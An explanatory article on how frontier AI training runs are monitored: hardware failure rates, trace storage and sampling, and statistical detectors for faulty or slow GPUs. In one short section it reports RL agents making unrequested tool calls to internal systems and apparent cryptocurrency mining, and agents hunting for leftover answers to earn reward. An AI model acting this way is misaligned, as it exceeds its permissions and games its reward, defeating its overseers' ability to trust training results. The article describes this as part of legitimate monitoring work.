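# Monitoring and anomaly detection in frontier AI training runs

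## What happens in a frontier training run, and what does it record?

A frontier training run is the computing job that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time until the model performs well on its data. The job runs for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, which are processors built to do many multiplications at once. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 GPUs.

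Engineers monitor a training run through telemetry, the measurements a system reports as it runs, such as temperatures, timings and error counts. Anomaly detection means looking for readings that differ from what engineers would expect given the rest of the system or its past behavior. Operators of any large computer cluster do something similar, but in a training run the model can learn the wrong thing even when every machine is working properly.

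Most runs have two large stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

### One step of pretraining

Before the run starts, software cuts the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a number, and packs the tokens into sequences. A batch is the set of sequences that the model processes in one step. At full size, a Llama 3 batch held about 16 million tokens.

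A model this large does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split each copy across a group of GPUs. They also run many such groups in parallel, each on its own share of the batch. One Llama 3 configuration had 128 copies of the model with 128 GPUs per copy, which accounts for all 16,384 GPUs. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Every worker process in the job has a number, called its rank, and usually has its own GPU.

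The step begins with prediction. At each position in a sequence the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of predicted tokens. A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

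Next the software works backwards through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which holds, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each copy has seen different text, so each arrives at a different gradient. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, calls these partial gradients: group i computes gᵢ from its own portion of the data, Dᵢ. The ranks must now combine them. They do so through collective communication, an exchange in which many ranks share data and wait for one another, and the result is one average for all N copies:

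g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The size of g is the gradient norm, which engineers plot beside the loss. Finally, the optimizer moves every parameter against the gradient. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the move. Meta used a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which also uses running averages of earlier gradients. All copies apply the same update, so they are identical when the next step begins.

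Then the cycle starts again. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), describes very large jobs in which an ordinary step takes about 20 seconds. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which the run can resume.

### Why one machine can hold up all the others

Training of this sort is synchronous, so no copy can start the next step until all ranks have finished exchanging gradients. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the technology company ByteDance, gives an example with four ranks passing pieces of data around. Rank 0 sends slowly, and at first only rank 0 is late. In the next round rank 1 falls behind because it is waiting for rank 0's piece, and in the round after that rank 2 falls behind too. All four finish together at the pace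 of the slowest. A rank or machine that works correctly but slowly is called a straggler, and it is hard to find because the whole group looks equally slow from outside.

A GPU that stops altogether does more damage because the exchange never finishes. In a fully synchronous job, every rank, including the thousands that were still working, has to return to the last checkpoint and repeat the steps taken since.

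Wrong numbers spread by the same route. One rank's hardware may return a bad gradient without raising an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. The exchange then mixes the bad values into the average, and every copy applies them. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the combined result no longer shows which rank the error came from.

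Hardware faults that are rare on a single GPU become routine in a large training run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of one H100, the GPU that Meta used, at about one per 50,000 hours, or one in nearly six years. At that rate, a job running on 16,384 H100s would have a failure about every three hours on average.

### How often a large run stops

Meta's own count of interruptions to Llama 3 pretraining is still the one other work quotes most. The job stopped 466 times during a 54-day window. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to configuration and data, and 419 were unexpected.

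Later papers cite this record in ways that seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues give 419 interruptions in 54 days, while Wan and colleagues write that hardware failures occurred about every 2.78 hours. The second figure is 54 days (1,296 hours) divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance. The 419 unexpected interruptions occurred every 3.09 hours on average. Both averages include interruptions that were not caused by hardware. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, or roughly one every four hours.

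The original paper also contains an error. It lists 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions under "Faulty GPU" and gives their share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The counts seem more reliable than the percentages because they add up to 419. Based on the counts, GPU problems made up 64% of the unexpected interruptions, compared with 58.7% in the paper's text.

Automation handled nearly all of this. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

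The Llama 3 figures date from 2024. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a newer public count for a model with 501 billion parameters. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs of a later generation. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and the job recovered 103 times in the remaining 20.2.

| Run and what was counted | GPUs | Period | Count | Average gap |
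|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, all interruptions | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 2.8 hours |
| Llama 3 405B, unexpected only | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3.1 hours |
| Beam, recoveries | 6,144 | 20.2 days | 103 | 4.7 hours |

Beam ran longer between interruptions than Llama 3, but it had far fewer GPUs that could fail. Its record per GPU is worse, with one recovery for about every 29,000 GPU-hours, against one unexpected interruption per 51,000 for Llama 3. The comparison is rough because the two companies counted different events on different hardware. After a stop, Beam's median wait until the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and the job then needed about another half hour to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Over the whole 21.9 days, 77% of the time went into steps that the final model kept.

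Larger runs lose more of their time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate from production data that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, a fully synchronous run would spend only 44% of its time training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by acting. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), which describes the training environments of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, divides a training step into a rollout, a reward and an update. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can read files, run commands and use other tools.

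*Sandman* (2026), a paper on a similar service, sets out the sequence for programming tasks. The model, acting as an agent, receives a description of a software problem and a copy of the code. Over many turns, it runs commands and edits files. When the model stops, the training software extracts its changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the code in a separate grading sandbox. The software then runs tests there, and the results become the reward.

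The update in that system uses group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a pass worth 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The usual formula also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The tests run only on the finished code, so the reward carries no information about how the agent produced it.

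Rollouts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the longest would leave most of the GPUs idle. Developers therefore let the stages overlap, updating the model from finished groups while other rollouts continue. Reflection used up to 1,920 GPUs for the updates and 8,576 for generating rollouts. This setup makes the run less dependent on any one machine. If GPUs generating rollouts crash, they lose the attempts they were handling, but the updates can continue. A crash in the part that does the updating still meant restarting the whole job, but only about 16% of the failures in Reflection's main reinforcement-learning run hit that part. Overlapping the stages adds a complication, because a single rollout can span several versions of the model. Reflection records which version produced each token.

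### Metrics, logs and traces

One type of training record is a metric, a number measured repeatedly during the run, such as the loss at each step. Besides loss and gradient norm, Reflection tracked the size of parameters and gradients in each layer and statistics on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text.

A log is a series of dated entries about events, such as a completed step, a saved checkpoint or an error message. Logs are easy to produce and read, but they record an event only if some software detects it. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) describes a job that logged step 37 at 9:06 one evening and then nothing more. There was no error message, and no process had crashed. After half an hour without a new entry, a watchdog program stopped the job and restarted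 it on a changed set of machines.

A trace is a time-ordered record of individual operations, with the start and end of each. Reflection's traces label each phase of the training loop with its rank, machine and step, so an engineer can see what a given rank was doing when the others began to wait. Deng and colleagues cite earlier tracing work in which one GPU could produce more than 100 megabytes of trace data per step, which would come to over 1.6 terabytes per step across 16,384 GPUs.

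Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning records the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before or between its actions), its tool calls with the output of each command, and its network traffic. Reflection routes outgoing requests through a shared service that logs them by sandbox. These records are ordinary logs and traces, but they capture behaviour, often in plain language, so judging them is closer to reading than to checking a threshold. Reflection's campaign produced more than 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, or roughly 40 per second.

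People can read only a tiny part of what a training run records, so they have to rely on automated detectors to select what to read. Recall is the share of real problems that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real problems. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, especially when problems are rare. For example, if 100 of a million rollouts are bad, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is below 1%.

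### Machines, calculation and learning

What a detector should look for depends on what has gone wrong. Hardware can fail, as when a GPU stops working, a network link drops, or a server slows down. These faults delay the run and show up in timings and error counts, even if finding the faulty machine takes a long time.

The calculation can also go wrong while the machines appear healthy. One cause is silent data corruption. Another is unstable learning, in which the hardware works correctly but the updates are so large that the loss rises sharply. Meta attributed only 6 of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. On a later job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent data corruption and other numerical errors, 5.5% of the total, and traced them all to seven servers.

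A model can also learn something its developers did not want even when the hardware and arithmetic are sound. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent trained at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that a firewall flagged attempts from the training servers to reach internal systems, along with traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team traced this activity to the agent's own tool calls in particular rollouts only after matching the times of the alerts against its telemetry and reinforcement-learning traces. The agent had made these calls even though none of its tasks included instructions to do anything of the kind.

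Misbehaviour can also raise the training score. Huang and colleagues found agents searching for leftover answers inside the sandbox and for existing solutions outside it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score without doing what the task was meant to require. An agent that succeeds this way passes its tests and earns the same reward as an honest solution would.

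## How do large systems decide which records to keep?

A full record of a large training run would be too big to store, let alone read. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, a paper on monitoring training jobs at the Chinese company Tencent, measured the output of a common profiler, a program that records each operation and how long it took. The profiler produced 48.76 MB per rank per step. On 10,000 GPUs at 15 steps a minute, that comes to

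48.76 MB × 10,000 × 15 ≈ 7.3 TB per minute,

or about 10.5 petabytes (10,500 TB) a day. Guan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *EROICA*, describe a similar service at Alibaba Cloud and give an even higher rate, about 100 MB per second from each worker, including hardware readings taken 10,000 times a second. For 10,000 GPUs that is 1 TB per second. Withana, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Campaign Knowledge Network*, gave the same figure as the expected disk-writing speed of an entire top supercomputer in 2024.

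These totals depend heavily on what each record contains. Zhou and colleagues' system keeps fewer details per operation and stores them in a compact format, which reduces a rank's trace to 443 KB per step. That is about 96 TB a day on 10,000 GPUs, and Tencent does write it to storage. *RankLens*, the tracing system in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026), normally records when the GPUs exchange data and how much, but not the data itself, which it captures in full only for selected diagnoses. The normal recording slowed training by less than 4% in tests with models of 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 8 to 64 GPUs.

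### Counters and samples

The records that take the least storage are counters that software reads at fixed intervals, such as a GPU's temperature or the number of bytes a network card has sent. Reading 100 eight-byte counters on each of 10,000 GPUs once a second produces only about 0.7 TB a day.

Such readings are too coarse to catch some faults. Common monitoring tools read GPU counters once a second or once every ten seconds, according to Guan and colleagues, but some hardware problems come in bursts shorter than a millisecond. If a network link stalls for one millisecond, its average throughput for that second falls by 0.1%, too little to notice. Counters also don't record which code was running. Engineers at Alibaba Cloud could find the cause of only 29.6% of performance problems through online monitoring, and another 63% needed offline experiments. The published percentages would all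 fit a total of just 27 cases, so they may be rough.

Engineers take samples so they can see individual operations without storing all of them. Much of the practice comes from web services, where a trace follows one user's request across many machines. In head sampling, the system decides at the start whether to keep a trace. *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, describes a common version in which software computes the decision from the request's ID. Every machine then gets the same result without contacting the others, so the system keeps either the whole trace or none of it. The first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, kept an average of one trace in 1,024, according to *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2014).

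That is plenty for estimating averages, but it usually misses rare faults. If the system keeps each trace with probability p and a fault occurs n times, the chance of having at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/1,024, a fault that occurs ten times has just under a 1% chance of leaving a trace. It would have to occur about 710 times to have a 50% chance.

Tail sampling waits until a request's outcome is known before deciding whether to keep its trace, so the system can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This saves storage, but the system still has to record every request and send all the data to a central collector. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, found that this could halve an application's throughput and add up to 200 MB per second of network traffic per machine. Tail sampling also needs about 100 times the collector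 capacity of a 1% head sample.

### Ring buffers

Writing a record to a machine's own memory takes few resources compared with sending it elsewhere, so a machine can record everything in a ring buffer and save the contents only if something goes wrong. The buffer has a fixed number of slots. Once they are full, each new record overwrites the oldest one, so the buffer holds only the most recent records.

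Zhang and colleagues compare their version, Hindsight, to a car's dashboard camera that saves its footage after a jolt. When one machine detects a symptom such as an error or a slow response, it reports the request's ID to a coordinator. Each machine that handled the request has stored pointers to its neighbours, and the coordinator follows these to collect all parts of the trace. Tracing every request reduced speed by less than 3.5%, even when each machine generated more than 200 MB of records per second. A machine has to detect the symptom before the buffers overwrite the relevant records, and the design assumes that a few tens of seconds is enough.

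PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a ring buffer for collective communication. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains that each rank records the type and order of its exchanges, the size and format of the data, the line of code that started each exchange, and whether the exchange is waiting to start, running or complete. The buffer does not record the numbers that the GPUs exchange. It holds 2,000 entries by default, according to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs*.

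A watchdog on each rank checks whether each exchange finishes within a time limit, which is ten minutes by default. If an exchange times out, PyTorch signals every rank to write its buffer to disk. The signal travels over a separate network channel, so even a rank with a stuck GPU can save its records. Diagnosing the problem requires records from all ranks because the first rank to time out is rarely the one that caused it. At Meta, nearly 100% of these dumps are complete.

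Analysis software then lines up the entries by sequence number and looks for mismatches. In PyTorch's tutorial, a test program has two ranks, and rank 0 starts an extra exchange. The aligned records show that rank 1 never joined it.

This design works well for hangs. The stuck ranks soon stop launching new exchanges, so the entries from just before the hang are not overwritten during the ten-minute wait. In a slowdown, however, the job keeps running and overwriting its entries. Operators also have to switch on the automatic dump, which is off by default. Meta enables it for all jobs on most of its training systems.

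At ByteDance, Deng and colleagues reserve a 512 MB buffer on each host for trace data, which software continually copies to a database. A job with 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 TB a day, and the company deletes the data after one day. It keeps the data that long partly so engineers can investigate abnormal events that match none of the detection rules.

Another option is to start detailed recording only after training slows down. At Alibaba Cloud, software by Guan and colleagues measures how long training steps take. If the average of the last 50 steps is more than 5% above the recent best, it profiles all workers for 20 seconds. This misses the start of the problem, but the team reports that performance problems in its clusters always persist until someone fixes them. Zhou and colleagues, however, describe a job with about 4,000 GPUs in which occasional steps took tens of times longer than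 usual because software was compiling code during the run. Normal speed returned after a few steps, so a profiler that starts after the slowdown could easily miss such a spike.

### Summaries that machines can merge

Another way to reduce the data is to replace individual records with statistics. For each function in the training program, Guan and colleagues keep its share of the time that determined the job's speed, along with the average and spread of its hardware use. This shrinks a worker's 20-second profile from about 3 GB to 30 KB, so the summaries for 10,000 workers take up 300 MB, which a single processor core can analyze.

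Zhou and colleagues sort the durations of operations into groups. For each group, they keep the number of operations, the median duration and the 99th percentile, which only 1% of the durations exceed. They need the groups because the same network operation can take several times longer at one point in a step than at another, when it moves more data, and a single median would hide this. The summaries reduce 10 MB of GPU records per rank per step to 2.7 KB, a factor of about 3,700.

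Machines often need to combine their summaries. The average duration across all ranks, for example, is useful for judging whether one rank is unusual. Suppose machines A and B have seen n_A and n_B operations with mean durations μ_A and μ_B. Each also stores M, the sum of the squared differences from its own mean, so its variance is M/n. The combined values are

n = n_A + n_B

μ = μ_A + (μ_B − μ_A) · n_B/n

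M = M_A + M_B + (μ_B − μ_A)² · n_A n_B/n

and the combined variance is M/n. The last term accounts for the gap between the two means.

Say that machine A measured 10, 12 and 14 milliseconds, and machine B measured 20 and 22. Then A stores n_A = 3, μ_A = 12 and M_A = 8, while B stores n_B = 2, μ_B = 21 and M_B = 2. Merging them gives

n = 5

μ = 12 + 9 × 2/5 = 15.6

M = 8 + 2 + 81 × 6/5 = 107.2

so the variance is 107.2/5 = 21.44 and the standard deviation is about 4.6 milliseconds. Calculating directly from all five measurements gives the same answer. If the machines had merely averaged their variances, weighted by count, they would have got 2, because that leaves out the difference between the machines.

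Apart from rounding, the order of merging does not affect the result. A server can therefore add each machine's contribution as it arrives, and no machine has to wait or resend its raw data. Medians are harder to merge, because the medians of two groups do not determine the median of the whole.

### Chimbuko, a filter beside the application

Ha, Jeong and colleagues (2020), from Brookhaven National Laboratory and other US institutions, applied this kind of merging in *Chimbuko*, a monitoring system for supercomputers. They wanted to analyze full traces while a scientific program was running and save only the unusual parts.

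Tracing software records an event whenever a function starts or ends, or a process sends or receives a message. It streams these events once a second to a detector on the same machine, so it does not have to write the full trace to disk. Each process has its own detector, which works out how long each function call took and which function made it.

The detector flags a call if its duration t is more than six standard deviations from the mean for that function:

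|t − μ| > 6σ

If call durations followed a normal distribution, about two in a billion would lie at least six standard deviations from the mean. Real durations often have longer tails, but under any distribution at most one in 36 can lie that far from the mean.

A detector with statistics from only its own process would treat that process as normal even if it had always been slow. Chimbuko therefore has a parameter server, which merges the statistics from all the detectors and sends the combined values back. The detectors do not pause for these updates. The server also counts the anomalies on each rank and feeds a live display, where users can pick out a suspicious rank and inspect its calls.

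Chimbuko saves each anomalous function call and up to five normal calls before and after it. The saved record includes the rank, the times, the surrounding function calls and messages, and details of the hardware and software. The detector adds all other calls to the running statistics and then discards them.

Ha and colleagues tested the system on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They used NWChem, a chemistry program, to simulate 1.2 million atoms in a model of cell membranes. At the largest scale, about 2,560 processes, they compared the stored data with and without Chimbuko, both for the full trace and for a smaller one that excluded functions NWChem's developers considered unhelpful.

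| Trace | Without Chimbuko | With Chimbuko | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,300 GB | 15.5 GB | 148-fold |
| Without the functions judged unhelpful | 117.5 GB | 5.5 GB | 21-fold |

The best result, a 148-fold reduction, would shrink 1 TB of trace data to about 6.8 GB. The average for full traces across all run sizes was 95-fold. The developers' selection cut the trace about 20-fold before Chimbuko examined anything.

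Chimbuko did less well on speed. At 2,560 processes, tracing alone added 18.3% to the running time, and tracing with Chimbuko added 24.6%. With 640 processes or fewer, the two together added 7% or less. Ha and colleagues present the 148-fold reduction as adding about six percentage points, but they timed only the runs with the smaller trace. Processing the full trace could add more. Even the measured overhead would be hard to accept in a frontier training run, where the system at Tencent adds less than 2%.

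They also checked whether splitting the work among many detectors changed the results. With 10 to 100 processes, the separate detectors were on average 97.6% as accurate as a single detector with access to all the data. The separate detectors took about 0.05 seconds regardless of the number of processes, while the single detector slowed down as processes were added. The accuracy figure only compares two versions of the same six-sigma rule, so it does not measure how many real problems the rule finds.

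In a case study, an NWChem scientist used the display to investigate a function called MD_NEWTON on rank 1164. It ran normally in step 70 but took almost three times as long in step 86. Comparing the two calls showed that the functions inside it had run much as usual, but one had started late. That delay would have been harder to spot without a normal call for comparison. The scientist also found a function that Chimbuko flagged often on every rank except rank 0. It fetched data about atoms held by other processes, and the amount of data varied with how the simulation had divided up the atoms, so the flagged calls were real outliers but not necessarily faults.

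### What the filter misses

A filter keeps the records its designers expected to matter. The six-sigma rule works well for a call that suddenly takes much longer than usual. It does not flag a function that has been slow on every rank from the start, because the slow calls determine the mean. A gradual slowdown can escape it for much the same reason. The running statistics may show signs of such a problem, but engineers cannot inspect individual calls that the system has discarded.

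Zhou and colleagues describe a job on about 4,000 GPUs that ran slower than expected without setting off any automatic alerts. One rank took about 1.9 times as long as comparable ranks on part of each step. This was within the normal range for the model, because differently shaped images could make durations vary two- to threefold. Engineers found the rank by looking through timing charts, then confirmed the problem in stored traces, which would not have existed if the system had saved traces only after an alert.

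Keeping a random sample of normal records shows engineers what ordinary operation looks like and lets them apply a new test to old data. OpenTelemetry points out that a sample can represent the whole, unlike a filtered set. The ten normal calls that Chimbuko keeps around an anomaly can't replace a random sample, because they come from the same place and time as the anomaly. The same reasoning supports random checks of model activity that no monitor has flagged.

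Suppose a filter examines 10 million records and flags 200, all of them real problems. The system also keeps a random sample of one in every 1,000 unflagged records, about 10,000 in total. Later, engineers develop a better test and find three more problems in the sample. Each sampled record stands for 1,000, so the filter probably missed about 3,000 problems, and its recall was only about 6%. Because this estimate is based on just three cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 8,800, though even 600 would mean that the filter had missed most of the real problems.

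Random samples are much less useful for very rare events. If n sampled records contain no examples of a problem, engineers can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. For a clean sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 cases among 10 million records. So it makes sense to keep both the anomalies and a random sample.

### When monitoring causes the failure

Recording takes up processor time, memory and network capacity that the job may need. Zhou and colleagues tested running two standard profilers throughout training. PyTorch's own profiler made steps 20% to 44% longer and eventually used up the available memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, a job on 8 GPUs produced invalid numbers at the tenth step, and a job on 32 GPUs hung during a data exchange. Neither failure occurred without the profiler. Engineers normally run these tools for short periods,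 so this was a severe test.

Strict limits can reduce the danger. When Hindsight, a system by Zhang and colleagues, runs out of buffer space, it discards new records so the application does not have to wait. But a limit on each machine does not protect a service that all the machines share.

On December 11, 2024, a new telemetry service at OpenAI took down ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the company's interface for developers. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company was trying to improve reliability by collecting more detailed measurements from its clusters. It managed the clusters with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A group of servers called the control plane administers each cluster, and the other machines run the programs.

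The new service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. If each of N machines sends a request that takes work proportional to N, the total load grows with N², so a cluster ten times larger has to handle 100 times the load. The control plane failed in most of OpenAI's large clusters.

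The working machines could have run for a while without the control plane, but they relied on it for DNS, the directory that programs use to find one another. Each machine had stored recent directory entries, which hid the problem at first. Services began to fail as those entries expired over the next 20 minutes, and by then the rollout had reached many more clusters.

OpenAI had tried the change on a test cluster the day before and seen no problems, because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size. Engineers had checked the new service's processor and memory use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* points out that software can pass all its functional tests and still fail this way, because the overload appears only under production conditions.

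Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. Customers began to notice problems at 3:16, and engineers identified the cause that same minute, but the last cluster did not recover until 7:38. The engineers needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and the overload had locked them out. They shrank the clusters, blocked some requests and added control-plane servers until they could get back in.

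The outage affected OpenAI's products, and the company did not mention training runs in its account. But a large training cluster may also have thousands of machines that run the same telemetry software and depend on shared control servers. OpenAI planned to roll out changes more gradually while monitoring the health of the clusters themselves, and to make its services less dependent on the control plane. It also planned to give engineers emergency access that would work even when the control plane was overloaded.

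## How is one faulty or slow machine found among thousands?

Most machines in a training job do nearly the same work at the same time, so engineers can look for a faulty machine by comparing each one with its peers, without deciding in advance what a healthy reading is. Fixed limits work badly because healthy readings differ between jobs. *Minder*, by Deng, Shi and colleagues, gives the example of a GPU temperature of 70°C, which is normal in one job but suspicious in another where the GPUs run at a lower clock speed. The paper describes a fault detector at ByteDance, where finding a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

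Slow machines are also common. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a five-month production record in which stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of the GPU time allocated to them.

### Outlier scores

The usual way to compare a machine with its peers is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between its reading and the average. For machine i with reading xᵢ,

zᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / s,

where x̄ is the mean and s the standard deviation across all machines at that moment. Chimbuko's six-sigma rule applies the same score to function calls.

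A faulty machine distorts its own z-score because its reading goes into both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose eight machines take 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.30 seconds to do the same calculation. The mean is 1.04 and the standard deviation is 0.099, so the slow machine has a z-score of 2.63. If it took 13 seconds instead of 1.3, its score would rise only to 2.65, because the standard deviation would grow along with the machine's distance from the mean.

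In a group of n machines, no z-score can exceed √(n − 1), so a rule that flags readings more than three standard deviations from the mean can never flag anything in a group of ten or fewer. Some real groups are that small. In one published 3,072-GPU configuration that Wang lists, only six ranks did each share of the work.

A median-based score avoids this problem. It replaces the mean with the median, m, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance from m:

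rᵢ = |xᵢ − m| / MAD.

In the example, m is 1.005 and the MAD is 0.01, so the slow machine scores 29.5. If the machine that took 1.02 seconds also slows to 1.30, the z-score of each slow machine drops to 1.73, while the median-based score stays at 29.5. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted list, so extreme readings have little effect on it as long as they make up less than half of the list.

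Wang's system, SCOUT, compares timings using a score of this kind. If the MAD is zero, as it is when most readings are identical, SCOUT switches to another measure of spread.

### Why step time is not enough

Even a good score fails when applied to the wrong measurement. Suppose eight machines must exchange gradients at the end of each step. Seven compute for 1.0 second, then wait 0.3 seconds for the eighth, which needs 1.3 seconds.

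| Machines | Computing | Waiting | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven healthy | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| One slow | 1.3 s | 0 s | 1.3 s |

All eight machines report a step time of 1.3 seconds, so no outlier score on step time can pick out the slow one. Waiting times reveal it, because it is the only machine that never waits.

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-D*, turned this pattern into a rule for clusters at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their software measures how long each rank spends in an exchange, including any time it waits for others. It compares the longest time, T_max, and the shortest, T_min, with a baseline, T_base, taken from the first exchanges of the job. The size of the slowdown is

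R = (T_max − T_base) / T_base.

If R repeatedly exceeds a threshold, usually about 3, the software calculates

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

to find out whether computing or communication is to blame.

Suppose the exchange in the example takes another 0.05 seconds. The healthy machines then spend 0.35 seconds in it and the slow one spends 0.05, which is also the baseline, so R = 6 and P = 1. A value of P near 1 means some rank arrived late because its computing was slow, and the software picks the rank that spent the least time in the exchange.

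If a bad network link had instead stretched the exchange to 0.35 seconds for everyone, T_min would equal T_max and P would be 0. Waiting times would no longer identify any rank, so the software would look for the rank sending or receiving data at the lowest rate. For values of P between about 0.4 and 0.6, it checks for both problems. Over a year at Ant Group, slow computing caused 81.8% of the slow exchanges, slow communication caused 11.1%, and a mixture of the two caused the rest.

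### Minder: comparing ordinary readings

Minder uses counters that the machines already report once a second, such as processor use and network traffic, so engineers do not have to change the training program. The readings are comparable because large training jobs divide computing, memory and communication evenly among machines.

No single counter reveals every fault. In seven months of ByteDance records, memory errors were the most common kind, at 38.9% of faults, and 80% of them showed up in CPU usage. Slowdowns in a machine's internal data link never showed up there, but all of them came with a jump in the signals that make other machines pause sending.

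Minder therefore checks one counter at a time, starting with the most informative. To choose the order, engineers calculated the highest z-score among the machines for each counter and labelled each period as normal or faulty. They then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to see which scores best separated normal periods from faulty ones. Pause signals came first, followed by CPU use and several measures of GPU activity.

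For each counter, the software works as follows:

1. It takes a few seconds of readings from each machine, for example eight, and passes them through a small neural network trained on mostly normal data. The network compresses the readings and reconstructs them, which removes much of the random noise.
2. It measures how far each machine's result is from every other machine's and adds up the distances. The machine with the highest total becomes a suspect if its normalised score is above a threshold.
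3. It moves forward one second and repeats the comparison. An alert goes out only if the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes.

If no machine meets these conditions, Minder moves on to the next counter.

On a set of 150 faults, Minder had a precision of 90.4% and a recall of 88.3%. Without the four-minute rule, brief fluctuations set off more false alarms, and precision fell to 75.7% and recall to 77.7%. The set included only faults that engineers could later trace to a specific machine, so it may leave out some of the hardest cases.

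Deng and colleagues say that Minder reacts within 3.6 seconds on average, but this covers only the time it takes to fetch and analyse the data. Minder runs about every eight minutes and needs four minutes of abnormal readings, so an alert would normally come 4 to 12 minutes after a fault begins. That is still much faster than a manual search, and it is usually early enough to be useful because most faults disturb the readings for more than four minutes before the job halts.

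### Tracing a delay back to its source

Minder's one-second readings often cannot show where a hang began, because a stalled exchange can block a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. In one case at ByteDance, a defective GPU made all ranks hang almost simultaneously, with no error message. Engineers could reproduce the problem only by running a test model for more than six hours.

Deng and colleagues built a second ByteDance system, Mycroft, to record how far each rank has got within an exchange. Because a delay soon reaches every rank, Mycroft can detect it by checking at most ten ranks every ten seconds. It raises an alarm if a sampled rank has completed no exchanges, if its data rate has fallen by half, or if the time between exchanges has doubled.

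The software then retrieves recent records from the other ranks in the affected group. If the job is stuck, it looks for the rank that has made the least progress. If the job is slow, it looks for a rank that keeps starting or finishing more than a second after the others.

Most ranks belong to several groups, so a delay can spread from one group to the next. Suppose GPUs 1, 2 and 3 exchange gradients, while GPU 2 also passes results to GPU 4. If GPU 1 is slow, GPU 4 will be late even though they never communicate directly. Mycroft finds delays in both groups and compares progress within each. GPU 2 is late because it is waiting for GPU 1, but GPU 1 is late because it is slow to prepare its own data, so the delay began there.

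The records can also narrow down which part has failed. An exchange splits data into chunks, and Mycroft counts how many the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have arrived. If the GPU has prepared ten chunks and the card has sent six, the cause is probably the network card or a receiver that is not ready. If all ten have arrived but the GPU has stopped preparing more, the GPU is the likely cause.

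The software that Gu and colleagues developed follows a similar procedure for hangs. It first looks for a rank that never entered the exchange. If every rank entered but only some completed it, those ranks were probably running a different operation from the others. If all are stuck, it picks the rank with the fewest completed sends and receives. Mismatched operations accounted for 58.9% of hangs at Ant Group and hardware faults for 29.3%. Mismatches usually come from the software, so under SCOUT's design, such a job restarts on the same machines after the error is corrected.

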